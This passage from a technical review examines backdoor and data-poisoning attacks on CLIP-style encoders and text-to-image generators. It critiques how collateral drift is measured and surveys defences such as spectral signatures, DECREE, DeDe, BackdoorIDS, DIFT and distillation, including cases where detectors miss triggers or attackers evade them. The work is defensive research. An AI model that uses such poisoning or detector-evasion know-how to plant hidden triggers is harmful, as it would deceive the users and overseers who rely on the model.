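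The score also depends on how much of an embedding is common to all prompts. *ASemConsist* (2025) found that in Stable Diffusion 3.5's CLIP encoder, one direction, unrelated to the prompt, dominates the vector that marks the end of the text. If a shared component like this made up 80% of every embedding's squared length, an attack could replace everything specific to a prompt with unrelated content, and the drift score would be only 0.2.

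Chen and Zhu also don't explain how they reduced the text encoder's output to one vector. CLIP's text encoder outputs a vector for every token, and they describe their embedding as the one that guides the diffusion model. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) explains that Stable Diffusion uses all of these vectors, including those for the padding that follows a short prompt. CLIP's training concentrates on the end-of-text vector, but the others also carry information from the rest of the prompt. *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (2026) gives the example of "An image of Church", where the vector for "Church" picks up weak traces of the words around it. The end-of-text vector could therefore drift a lot while the vector for "grayscale" drifts only a little, or the other way round.

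### What happens to the pictures

In one of Chen and Zhu's examples, a user asks for a black-and-white photo of a cat and gets a colour picture. To measure such failures, they generated two images for each prompt from the same random seed, one with the clean encoder and one with the poisoned encoder. A separate, clean CLIP model scored how well each image matched the prompt. The change in score is the poisoned image's score minus the clean image's, so a negative change means poisoning made the match worse.

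In the black-and-white attack, the changes for target-related prompts reached −0.10, a drop of about a third, while those for the controls stayed near zero. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming equal variances, gave t = −3.61 and p < 0.001. With one value per prompt and 120 prompts in each group, this t corresponds to a difference of about 0.47 standard deviations, so the typical effect is moderate and the −0.10 is an extreme value.

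The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because the 120 prompts are not independent. Each subject appears six times with descriptors that mean nearly the same thing. If all six prompts for a subject gave the same result, there would be only 20 independent values per group, and t would shrink to about −1.5, which is not significant. The correct t lies between that value and the reported one. A test that paired each black-and-white prompt with a control for the same subject could be more sensitive than either calculation.

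Poisoning could completely remove the requested style without reducing the neighbourhood's dimensions. If it shifted every black-and-white prompt by the same vector, to where the encoder used to put prompts for ordinary photographs, the neighbourhood would keep its shape. But the image network would draw colour pictures, because the encoder would have lost the difference between black-and-white prompts and other prompts.

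The colour pictures also don't fit easily with the idea that neighbours are pulled towards the target. The target is a black-and-white photo, so a prompt that moved closer to it should produce a picture at least as black-and-white as before. Chen and Zhu don't report whether the prompts moved towards the target or away. One could check this by comparing the drift with the clean encoder's black-and-white direction (the average black-and-white embedding minus the average control embedding).

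For the dog attack, the average match didn't get worse (t = 0.21, p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu nevertheless argue that a vulnerable minority of dog prompts suffers "severe, targeted failures". Their evidence is how far the match fell for the worst-affected prompts in each group:

| Quantile | Dog-related prompts | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.0185 | −0.0126 | −0.0059 |
| 5% | −0.0261 | −0.0229 | −0.0032 |
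| 1% | −0.0415 | −0.0423 | +0.0008 |

The difference shrinks and then reverses towards the 1% quantile, whereas it should grow if poisoning severely damaged a few prompts. With 120 prompts, the 5% quantile depends on about six prompts and the 1% quantile on one or two. A rough calculation that treats the scores as normally distributed puts the sampling error of the difference at 5% at about 0.004, which is larger than the difference itself. Only the difference at 10% is noticeably larger than its sampling error, at about twice the size, and it is small compared with the −0.10 in the black-and-white attack.

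Chen and Zhu suggest that object concepts occupy compact regions, so the damage stays local, while a style is a direction shared by many prompts. This is plausible, but they tested only two styles and one object with this attack. CLIP similarity may also be worse at detecting a confusion between breeds than a missing style, because a picture of a generic dog still matches "a husky" fairly well.

### Why general tests miss the damage

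Struppek and colleagues concluded that their attack is hard to notice on clean prompts. Chen and Zhu attribute this to averaging, which can hide local damage here as it can in an image encoder's accuracy. If 1% of captions ask for a black-and-white picture and the match for each one falls by 0.10, the average over all captions falls by only 0.001. If 1% of captions had a drift score of 0.19 and the rest had 0.02, the average cosine similarity would still round to 0.98.

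The other measures that Struppek and colleagues used have little to do with styles. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, not whether each image matches its prompt. ImageNet accuracy measures how well the text encoder works for identifying objects. The only images for which they computed CLIP similarity were made with the trigger. They compared these with the attacker's target prompt, which measures how well the attack works. The small drop that Chen and Zhu quote from earlier work, from about 0.30 to 0.28, therefore seems to be a poor guide to damage on clean prompts.

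The same experiments include a control. Struppek and colleagues trained some encoders with only the term that keeps clean embeddings in place, and others with only the backdoor term. The table shows averages for the version of the attack that replaces the whole prompt.

| Encoder | Cosine similarity to clean embeddings | FID | ImageNet-V2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.82% |
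| Fine-tuned without the backdoor term | 0.99 | 17.68 | 69.11% |
| Poisoned | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.24% |
| Poisoned without the preservation term | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.21% |

The encoder fine-tuned without a backdoor did slightly worse than the poisoned one on both FID and accuracy, so fine-tuning alone could explain the small decline in both. Fine-tuning also explains some of the drift, even though the encoder started out identical to the one it was supposed to match. This is probably because the optimiser, AdamW, rescales even tiny gradients and shrinks the weights a little at every step.

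Without the preservation term, the attack disrupts the embeddings of almost all prompts, as the last row shows. Black-and-white prompts may drift most because the sample of ordinary captions used for that term contains too few of them. Adding more to the sample would test this explanation.

### What the PCA measured

Chen and Zhu plotted the drift of each prompt on two shared principal axes. The controls sit close together, while the black-and-white prompts spread out in several groups along a few directions. EVR@2 here is the share of the neighbours' relative drift that lies on two axes. It was generally higher for black-and-white prompts than for controls, but Chen and Zhu show it only as curves, without numerical values.

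They then repeated the PCA inside each layer of the encoder. In the black-and-white attack, a few components accounted for most of the drift's variance in every layer. In the dog attack, the variance was spread over more components, and the pattern was less consistent across layers.

These results suggest that the style attack shifts nearby prompts in a few common directions. They don't show that the prompts have lost dimensions, because the rank inequality implies that such concentrated drift can stretch a neighbourhood more easily than flatten it. If anything, the plot shows that drift varies more among black-and-white prompts than among controls.

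One of Chen and Zhu's figures shows the embeddings themselves. According to its caption, the style clusters are separate in the clean encoder but overlap in the poisoned one, and they call this overlap "partial manifold collapse". They give no spectrum or total variance for these embeddings. Overlapping clusters would fit the colour pictures, but the prompts within each style could still vary along as many directions as before.

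The choice of prompts may also explain part of the difference in EVR@2. Ignoring hyphens, the six black-and-white descriptors vary along only three directions if the effects of the style word and the noun are additive. The first two principal components then explain at least 67% of the variance in any drift that depends on the wording in this way. The six neutral descriptors, which include "portrait photo", "close-up photo" and "high quality photo", vary along five directions, so their minimum is 40%. This gap can arise without poisoning. Chen and Zhu's optional random suffixes would add directions to both groups and probably narrow it.

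Near-synonyms can also inflate the sensitivity ratio, which divides the difference in drift between two prompts by the distance between their clean embeddings. Suppose random changes during fine-tuning make the drift of any two prompts differ by about 0.1. If the clean embeddings are 0.5 apart, the ratio is 0.2. If they are 0.1 apart, as two near-synonyms might be, the ratio is 1. This effect could explain why Chen and Zhu found a higher ratio for black-and-white prompts than for controls. If near-synonyms drift in nearly the same way, the effect would be smaller.

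The consistency across layers is weaker evidence than it appears. Each layer in a transformer adds its output to its input, so a single concentrated change in an early layer could show up in every later one. The black-and-white and dog attacks are also hard to compare, because Chen and Zhu used different prompts for each. Measuring the drift of the same prompts under both attacks would separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the wording.

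Chen and Zhu fine-tuned a clean encoder on general images and captions as a harmless control, but they report only how its CLIP similarity changed on general prompts, not its drift score, sensitivity ratio or EVR@2 for black-and-white prompts. Differences between embeddings can be concentrated in a few directions in clean models too. *Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) analysed sets of difference vectors between embeddings within each of two models, CLIP and the image encoder DINOv2. Several of these sets were strongly anisotropic, and their effective rank varied widely between datasets.

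### Which weights the attack changes

Chen and Zhu also tested a backdoor that uses textual inversion, which adds a placeholder token to the vocabulary and trains only that token's input vector, without changing the rest of the text encoder. With a black-and-white target, prompt–image similarity barely changed for either target-related or control prompts, apart from a few negative outliers. They conclude that token-only attacks are more localised than attacks that fine-tune the whole encoder.

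The conclusion is right, but it follows from the experiment's design. If a prompt doesn't contain the placeholder and the rest of the encoder stays frozen, the encoder's output is unchanged. With the same random seed, the picture should be the same too, so the change in similarity should be zero. The outliers must have another cause, such as small numerical differences between runs. The experiment is therefore useful for estimating measurement noise, which readers can compare with the small differences in the dog attack, but it doesn't explain why a fine-tuned encoder's neighbourhoods drift.

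Nightshade, an attack that Shawn Shan and colleagues published in 2024, adds mismatched pairs of images and captions to the training data, such as chandeliers labelled as birds. With enough of these pairs, the generator draws the wrong thing for an ordinary word. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up that Shan co-wrote, assumes that the text encoder "remain[s] fixed" while the model trains on the poisoned data. It places the damage in the cross-attention layers, where the image network learns to use the text vectors. Chen and Zhu nevertheless list Nightshade among the attacks on text encoders.

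If the text encoder stays fixed, every prompt has a drift score of exactly 0. Chen and Zhu trained their version of Nightshade on 100 mislabelled pictures of pets, and they report that drift was largest for trigger prompts, smaller for target-related prompts about cats and smallest for controls, the same order as in the black-and-white attack. Their training must therefore have changed the text encoder. They say only that they trained a diffusion model "with a latent-diffusion objective" and don't list the weights they updated. The result may well be real, but it applies to a modified version of the attack, and there is no matching run on 100 correctly labelled pet pictures.

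Chen and Zhu also found that pictures matched cat prompts less well after this attack. That finding is evidence about the embeddings only if the image network stayed frozen. Ding and colleagues note that Nightshade's effect on one concept spreads to related concepts, in their setting without any change to the text vectors. The prompt "a cat" could keep exactly the same embedding and still produce the wrong picture, because the image network has learned to map that embedding to different images.

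### Measurements of the embeddings themselves

Clean CLIP encoders already have uneven embeddings. *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space* (2026) reviews evidence that they are far from evenly spread over the sphere, even though the training loss should encourage an even spread. The degree of unevenness depends on the model. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (2026) found that the effective rank of text embeddings, computed from singular values using RankMe, rises substantially as the text encoder gets larger.

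*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) compares the clean text encoder of Stable Diffusion v1.4 with versions fine-tuned in attempts to stop the model from producing nude images. This training is meant for safety, but it resembles a backdoor attack in form. One loss term moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts to safe targets, and another keeps each harmless prompt near its original embedding. Struppek and colleagues had suggested using their backdoor method to erase such concepts.

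Yousaf and colleagues measured two properties of the embeddings of harmless prompts. One is the total variance of the embeddings after each is scaled to length 1, as a fraction of the original encoder's. The other is the overlap between each prompt's nearest neighbours before and after fine-tuning, which is 1 if the neighbours are all the same. They judged the pictures using TIFA, a benchmark based on questions about each image, such as how many dogs it shows. The table gives their results for two of the safety methods.

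| Encoder | Total variance | Neighbour overlap | TIFA | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 1.00 | 76.3 | 17.23 |
| DES | 0.80 | 0.52 | 71.6 | 16.23 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.72 | 0.50 | 63.1 | 20.67 |

With DES, FID improved while the pictures became less faithful to their prompts, so a general test again failed to detect damage. The damage varied by prompt category. Prompts about food kept only 68% of their variance, and their TIFA score fell by 13 points. Categories that lost more variance tended to have larger drops in TIFA (a correlation of −0.86 between the variance ratio and the drop). This is a correlation over about a dozen categories, so it doesn't prove that the lost variance caused the errors.

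These results weaken the case for treating local damage as a sign of an attack. Safety training with no hidden trigger also pulled harmless prompts together and rearranged their neighbours, even though it included a term meant to keep them in place. Yousaf and colleagues point out that this term treats each prompt separately, so small shifts can add up to a change in how prompts relate to each other. The preservation term in the Rickrolling attack has the same weakness. Harmless customisation can also distort a generator's images. *Mitigating Semantic Collapse in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment* (2025) shows this with DreamBooth, a method for teaching a generator a new subject, and reduces the distortion by correcting the subject's embedding.

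The "semantic collapse" that Yousaf and colleagues report may not be dimensional collapse, because uniform shrinking also lowers the total variance. The neighbour overlap of 0.52 rules out purely uniform shrinking, since each prompt kept only about two-thirds of its neighbours and uniform shrinking would have kept them all. Some directions must therefore have changed more than others, but we can't tell whether any disappeared without a spectrum.

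## Can a spectrum reveal a poisoned encoder, and can the damage be repaired?

A spectrum can help find poisoned items in a training set, but a low effective rank is weak evidence that someone has tampered with an encoder. A defender who has the training data can use PCA to look for items whose embeddings stand out. Someone who has only the encoder must judge it by its responses to test inputs, unless a trusted clean version is available for comparison. Repair can also be incomplete, because disabling a trigger doesn't necessarily return the embeddings of surrounding concepts to their original positions.

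### Finding poisoned samples

The best-known spectral method comes from Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, who studied classifiers trained on labelled images. In a typical attack, some images in the target class contain a trigger and carry a false label. The network learns to respond to the trigger, so the embeddings of these images share a feature that the rest of the class lacks. *SCRUB-FL* (2026), a recent defence that still uses the method, describes the calculation. For each class, the defender finds the mean embedding h̄ and the first principal axis v₁, then scores every image:

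score(x) = |(h(x) − h̄) · v₁|

The score uses an absolute value because the sign of a principal axis is arbitrary. The defender removes the images with the highest scores and retrains. Tran and colleagues often removed every poisoned image this way, and the retrained network's error rate on triggered images came within 1% of a clean network's.

The method works if the poisoned images dominate the first axis. Suppose they make up a share ε of the class, have the same spread as the clean images, and have a mean that differs from the clean mean by a vector Δ. They then add

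ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

to the variance along Δ. Take a class with a variance of 4 along its widest axis and 1 along Δ, which is perpendicular to that axis and has length 6. With 10% poison, the variance along Δ rises from 1 to 4.24, so Δ becomes the first principal axis. Poisoned images then have an average projection of 5.4 and clean ones −0.6. With 1% poison, the variance rises only to 1.36. The first axis still reflects ordinary variation within the class, and the scores reveal nothing about the trigger.

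This signature is almost the opposite of dimensional collapse. The poisoned images raise EVR@1 by increasing the class's variance in one direction without reducing it in the others.

Labels also matter in this calculation, because poison that makes up 1% of a dataset with ten equal classes makes up about 9% of the class whose label it carries. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports a 100% success rate for every attack on models of program code with as little as 1% poison. Contrastive encoders usually train without labels, so a defender would have to run PCA on the whole dataset. If poison makes up 0.5% of ImageNet-100, it adds only about half as much variance as an ordinary class at the same distance from the rest of the data.

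Labels aren't always enough either. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested the filter on a new attack, using Tran and colleagues' default threshold. The researchers made detection easier by running the filter only on the class that contained the poisoned images. It flagged 135 images in that class, 100 of whose images were poisoned. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 15 of the poisoned images, but in most tests the filter caught none.

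A defender without labels can look for unusually dense groups of embeddings instead. *DIFT* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) measures the distance from each training image's embedding to its k-th nearest neighbour and treats those with the smallest distances as suspects. Some clean images also have close neighbours, so the method compares each suspect with ten known clean images per class. A clean suspect should lie near the examples of some class, while a poisoned one may lie far from all of them. The method repeats this after each epoch until the list of suspects stabilises, then adds other images with similar embeddings to the list.

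Filtering a large training set for poison can remove far more clean images than poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues tested PatchSearch, a defence designed for patch triggers, against their Noisy Alignment attack. With MoCo v2, it removed 38,710 images, about 30% of the training set. Only 0.8% of the removed images were poisoned, and more than half of the poisoned images remained in the training set. After retraining, the attack still succeeded 61.0% of the time.

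Other detectors check each input while the encoder is in use. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) trains a decoder to reconstruct an image from its embedding and a few visible patches. If a trigger gives a picture of a cat the embedding of an aeroplane, the decoder may produce an aeroplane in the cat's colours, and the detector flags the input because the two images don't match. The defender can train the decoder on unlabelled public images, so they don't need the encoder's training data.

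*BackdoorIDS* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) needs no extra images. It divides an image into 256 patches, hides them one after another in random order and embeds the image at each step. The embedding of a clean image changes gradually. The embedding of a triggered image barely changes while the trigger still works, because the encoder largely ignores everything else, then jumps when the trigger stops working. To detect this jump, the method clusters the embeddings, using a radius equal to a constant times the typical distance between the first five. It flags the image if the sequence splits into more than one cluster.

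The table shows how the two methods performed on three attacks when 5% of the test images contained a trigger.

| Attack and test images | DeDe: triggers caught | DeDe: false alarms | BackdoorIDS: triggers caught | BackdoorIDS: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, house numbers | 89.0% | 18.5% | 95.8% | 17.4% |
| BadCLIP, ImageNet photographs | 55.1% | 28.0% | 95.8% | 25.8% |
| BadVision, captioned photographs | 7.0% | 29.7% | 97.0% | 23.8% |

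DeDe flagged clean captioned photographs four times as often as triggered ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reconstructing complex scenes.

### Scanning an encoder without a clean copy

The spectrum of ordinary images can't reveal the tight cluster that triggered images form, because none of the ordinary images is in it. DECREE, the scanner that Feng and colleagues developed, therefore searches for a trigger that would create such a cluster:

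1. Start with a random pattern and a mask that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces.
2. Apply them to a batch of clean images and compute the average cosine similarity between the resulting embeddings.
3. Adjust the pattern and mask to make the mask as small as possible while keeping the average similarity above 0.99.
4. Flag the encoder if the final mask is less than 10% of the largest possible size.

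DECREE measures how small a change to the images can remove almost all the variance of their embeddings. In a clean encoder, only a pattern that covers most of each image should be able to do this. DECREE therefore tests for something close to complete collapse, not dimensional collapse.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 111 clean and 333 backdoored encoders. It wrongly flagged two clean encoders and missed three backdoored ones. In a timing test, it took 15 to 20 seconds per encoder. However, for attacks with an image as the target, they included only encoders on which the attack succeeded at least 99% of the time. They also found that DECREE may miss triggers spread over the whole image. An attacker who knew how it worked could evade it, although the attack's success rate on one task then fell from 99.9% to 69.9%. DECREE doesn't search for text triggers, so it can't check the prompt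 encoder of an image generator.

Chen and colleagues tested DECREE and DeDe on Noisy Alignment and, for comparison, on BadEncoder. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random poisoned case as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Attack | AUC, CIFAR-10 | AUC, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | Noisy Alignment | 0.96 | 0.31 |
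| DECREE | BadEncoder | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| DeDe | Noisy Alignment | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| DeDe | BadEncoder | 0.93 | 0.67 |

An AUC of 0.31 is worse than guessing, because the detector usually ranks clean cases as more suspicious than poisoned ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that attacks in high-dimensional spaces are hard to detect. A looser cluster could be part of the reason. DECREE requires a similarity of 0.99, but the variances in their plots suggest that triggered images reach an average of only 0.9. If so, even the attacker's own trigger wouldn't meet the requirement.

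But in Chen and colleagues' tests, DECREE also did no better than guessing against BadEncoder on ImageNet-100, whereas Feng and colleagues used it to detect all 36 of their backdoored ImageNet encoders without a false alarm. The results aren't directly comparable, because Chen and colleagues define their scores in terms of poisoned samples, while DECREE gives one verdict per encoder. The low figures may reflect how Chen and colleagues applied DECREE as well as how hard the attack is to detect.

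Hou and colleagues point out that some newer attacks keep the embeddings of triggered images close to those of clean images, which weakens any detector that relies on a visible gap between the two. In *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find that spectral filters, an older defence, work against many mislabelled and patch-based poisons, but that tampering with a published model's weights may leave no clear trace in the training data.

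### How much an alarm is worth

Even a fairly accurate test gives mostly false alarms if poisoned encoders are rare. Suppose one encoder in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a test for low effective rank flags 80% of poisoned encoders and 20% of clean ones. These rates are assumptions, but a 20% false-alarm rate is plausible because many healthy models have steep spectra. Among 100,000 encoders, the test would flag 80 of the 100 poisoned ones and 19,980 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 0.4% of the flagged encoders would be poisoned.

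In general, if a share π of encoders is poisoned and the test flags a share t of poisoned encoders and f of clean ones, the probability that a flagged encoder is poisoned is

πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

The table compares the assumed low-rank test with a scanner that has the error rates DECREE had on 444 encoders (t = 99.1%, f = 1.8%).

| Share of encoders poisoned | Flagged encoders actually poisoned, low-rank test | Flagged encoders actually poisoned, DECREE's rates |
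|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 36% |
| 10% | 31% | 86% |

DECREE wrongly flagged two of 111 clean encoders, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of anywhere from about 0.2% to 6%. If 0.1% of encoders are poisoned, the chance that a flagged encoder is poisoned is therefore between about 2% and 30%.

An alarm multiplies the odds of poisoning by t/f, which is 4 for the low-rank test and 55 for DECREE. If both tests flagged the same encoder and their errors were independent, the probability of poisoning would rise from 0.1% to 18%. Low rank could therefore support other evidence, but only if poisoned encoders have low rank more often than clean ones. If both have it equally often, t/f is 1 and a low-rank alarm doesn't change the odds.

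The same arithmetic applies to individual inputs. In one of Huang and colleagues' tests of BackdoorIDS, 632 of 12,630 traffic-sign images contained a trigger. BackdoorIDS flagged 523 of them along with 2,138 clean images, so about four out of five alarms were false. If only one image in 1,000 had a trigger, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct. Huang and colleagues report that BackdoorIDS can still catch many triggers with almost no false alarms at a different setting, so a stricter setting than the default suits users who expect few attacks.

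### Comparing an encoder with a trusted version

A defender with a trusted clean version doesn't have to guess what a normal spectrum looks like. If the suspect encoder should be an exact copy, a checksum shows whether the files are identical, so PCA is unnecessary. Abbasi and colleagues recommend such integrity checks, along with records of where a model came from. Comparing embeddings is useful when the two encoders should differ, for example because someone says they fine-tuned the suspect one on medical images.

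The defender can then compute the drift of each input, but low-rank drift is not a sign of an attack either. When Chen and Zhu explain why a style backdoor might cause low-rank changes, they cite LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that limits the change in a weight matrix to a low rank. Suppose LoRA changes only an encoder's last linear layer, by a matrix ΔW of rank 8. An input that reaches this layer as a vector a then drifts by ΔWa, so the drift of every input lies in the same eight-dimensional subspace, whether or not the training data was poisoned.

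The concepts that drift are more informative than the number of directions the drift occupies. Medical fine-tuning should move medical prompts most, so a large drift among prompts for black-and-white photographs would need another explanation. But the defender has to think of testing those prompts, and checking 1,000 concepts with a false-alarm rate of 1% each would flag about ten even in a harmless encoder. The defender can fine-tune control encoders on the stated data to estimate how much drift to expect, then inspect the full spectra of the few concepts that exceed it.

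### Removing the trigger

Distillation trains a student encoder to imitate the embeddings that a teacher encoder produces for clean inputs. Because these inputs don't contain the trigger, the student sees no examples of the backdoor. Chen and colleagues tested distillation against the Noisy Alignment attack, using clean subsets of 5%, 10% and 25% of the data. The attack's success rate fell below 1%, but accuracy on clean images also fell significantly.

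In *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, Han, Song and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of distillation on encoders they had poisoned with BadEncoder. The defender had 5% of the clean training images and used them to fine-tune the poisoned encoder. The fine-tuned encoder then served as the teacher. The table gives averages over three classification tasks.

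| Repair | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.17% | 75.92% |
| Fine-tuning only (the teacher) | 21.60% | 68.03% |
| Distillation into the poisoned encoder | 27.50% | 69.54% |
| Distillation into an untrained encoder | 17.48% | 70.22% |
| Distillation into an encoder first trained on the clean images | 15.27% | 68.81% |

Distilling into the poisoned encoder left more of the backdoor in place than fine-tuning alone, and the attack still succeeded 51.71% of the time on house numbers. Han and colleagues suggest that the backdoor stays inactive on clean inputs, so training on them does little to remove it. A student that starts untrained has no backdoor to remove, and here it was also the most accurate of the repaired encoders.

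DIFT intervenes during training instead. After finding the poisoned images, it pushes their embeddings apart by minimising

−(average distance between pairs) + λ(average squared length)

where the second term stops the embeddings from growing without limit. The loss also favours using many directions. If embeddings of length 1 sit in two equal groups at opposite ends of a line, half of the pairs are a distance of 2 apart and half coincide, so the average distance is 1. If the embeddings spread over many perpendicular directions, the average approaches 1.41. With squared distances, both arrangements would score 2, and the loss would not discourage a collapse to a line.

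With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, this cut one attack's success rate from 99.0% to 2.0%, while accuracy fell only from 87.4% to 87.0%. On ImageNet-100, the success rate fell from 49.1% to 5.3% and accuracy from 50.2% to 45.9%. When Zhu and colleagues left out the step that pushes the embeddings apart, the CIFAR-10 attack still succeeded 86.4% of the time, so finding the poison partway through training and continuing without it was not enough to remove the backdoor.

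### Restoring the neighbours

These studies evaluate repairs by attack success and overall accuracy, neither of which shows whether the target's neighbours have returned to their original positions. Chen and Zhu argue that the neighbours often won't return. Their example is T2IShield, a defence for image generators that edits a trigger so that it affects the encoder no more than an empty prompt would. A prompt without the trigger should keep nearly the same embedding after the edit, so any drift caused by the poisoning remains.

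The argument is plausible, but Chen and Zhu report no measurements of drift before and after such a repair. An edit to weights that all prompts share could also move the neighbours, in either direction. For instance, safety fine-tuning rearranged harmless prompts in the encoders that Yousaf and colleagues studied.

Distillation may preserve the damage more directly, because the student learns to reproduce the teacher's embeddings of clean inputs. If the teacher embeds "grayscale photo" in the wrong place, a student that imitates it perfectly will do the same, even if the student never learned the trigger.

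Chen and Zhu propose aligning the poisoned encoder with a clean reference on a diverse set of prompts, while keeping prompts with similar meanings close together. But an encoder could fully satisfy the second requirement by giving all similar prompts the same embedding. A safer loss would compare the distances between prompts in the repaired and clean encoders, and penalise distances that are too small as much as those that are too large.

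The choice of prompts matters just as much. The Rickrolling attack includes a term that aligns ordinary captions with the clean encoder, but black-and-white prompts still drifted. A repair that used the same kind of captions could fail to correct that drift. The defender doesn't know the target, so the prompts would have to cover many styles and objects, with enough variation in each to restore every direction the clean neighbourhood uses.

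A defender who has a suitable clean reference could use it in place of the poisoned encoder. Realignment is worthwhile only if the poisoned encoder has learned something that the reference lacks, such as a specialised vocabulary. Aligning every prompt with the reference would then erase the useful changes too, so the defender would have to decide which prompts to leave out, and a backdoor's target could be among them.
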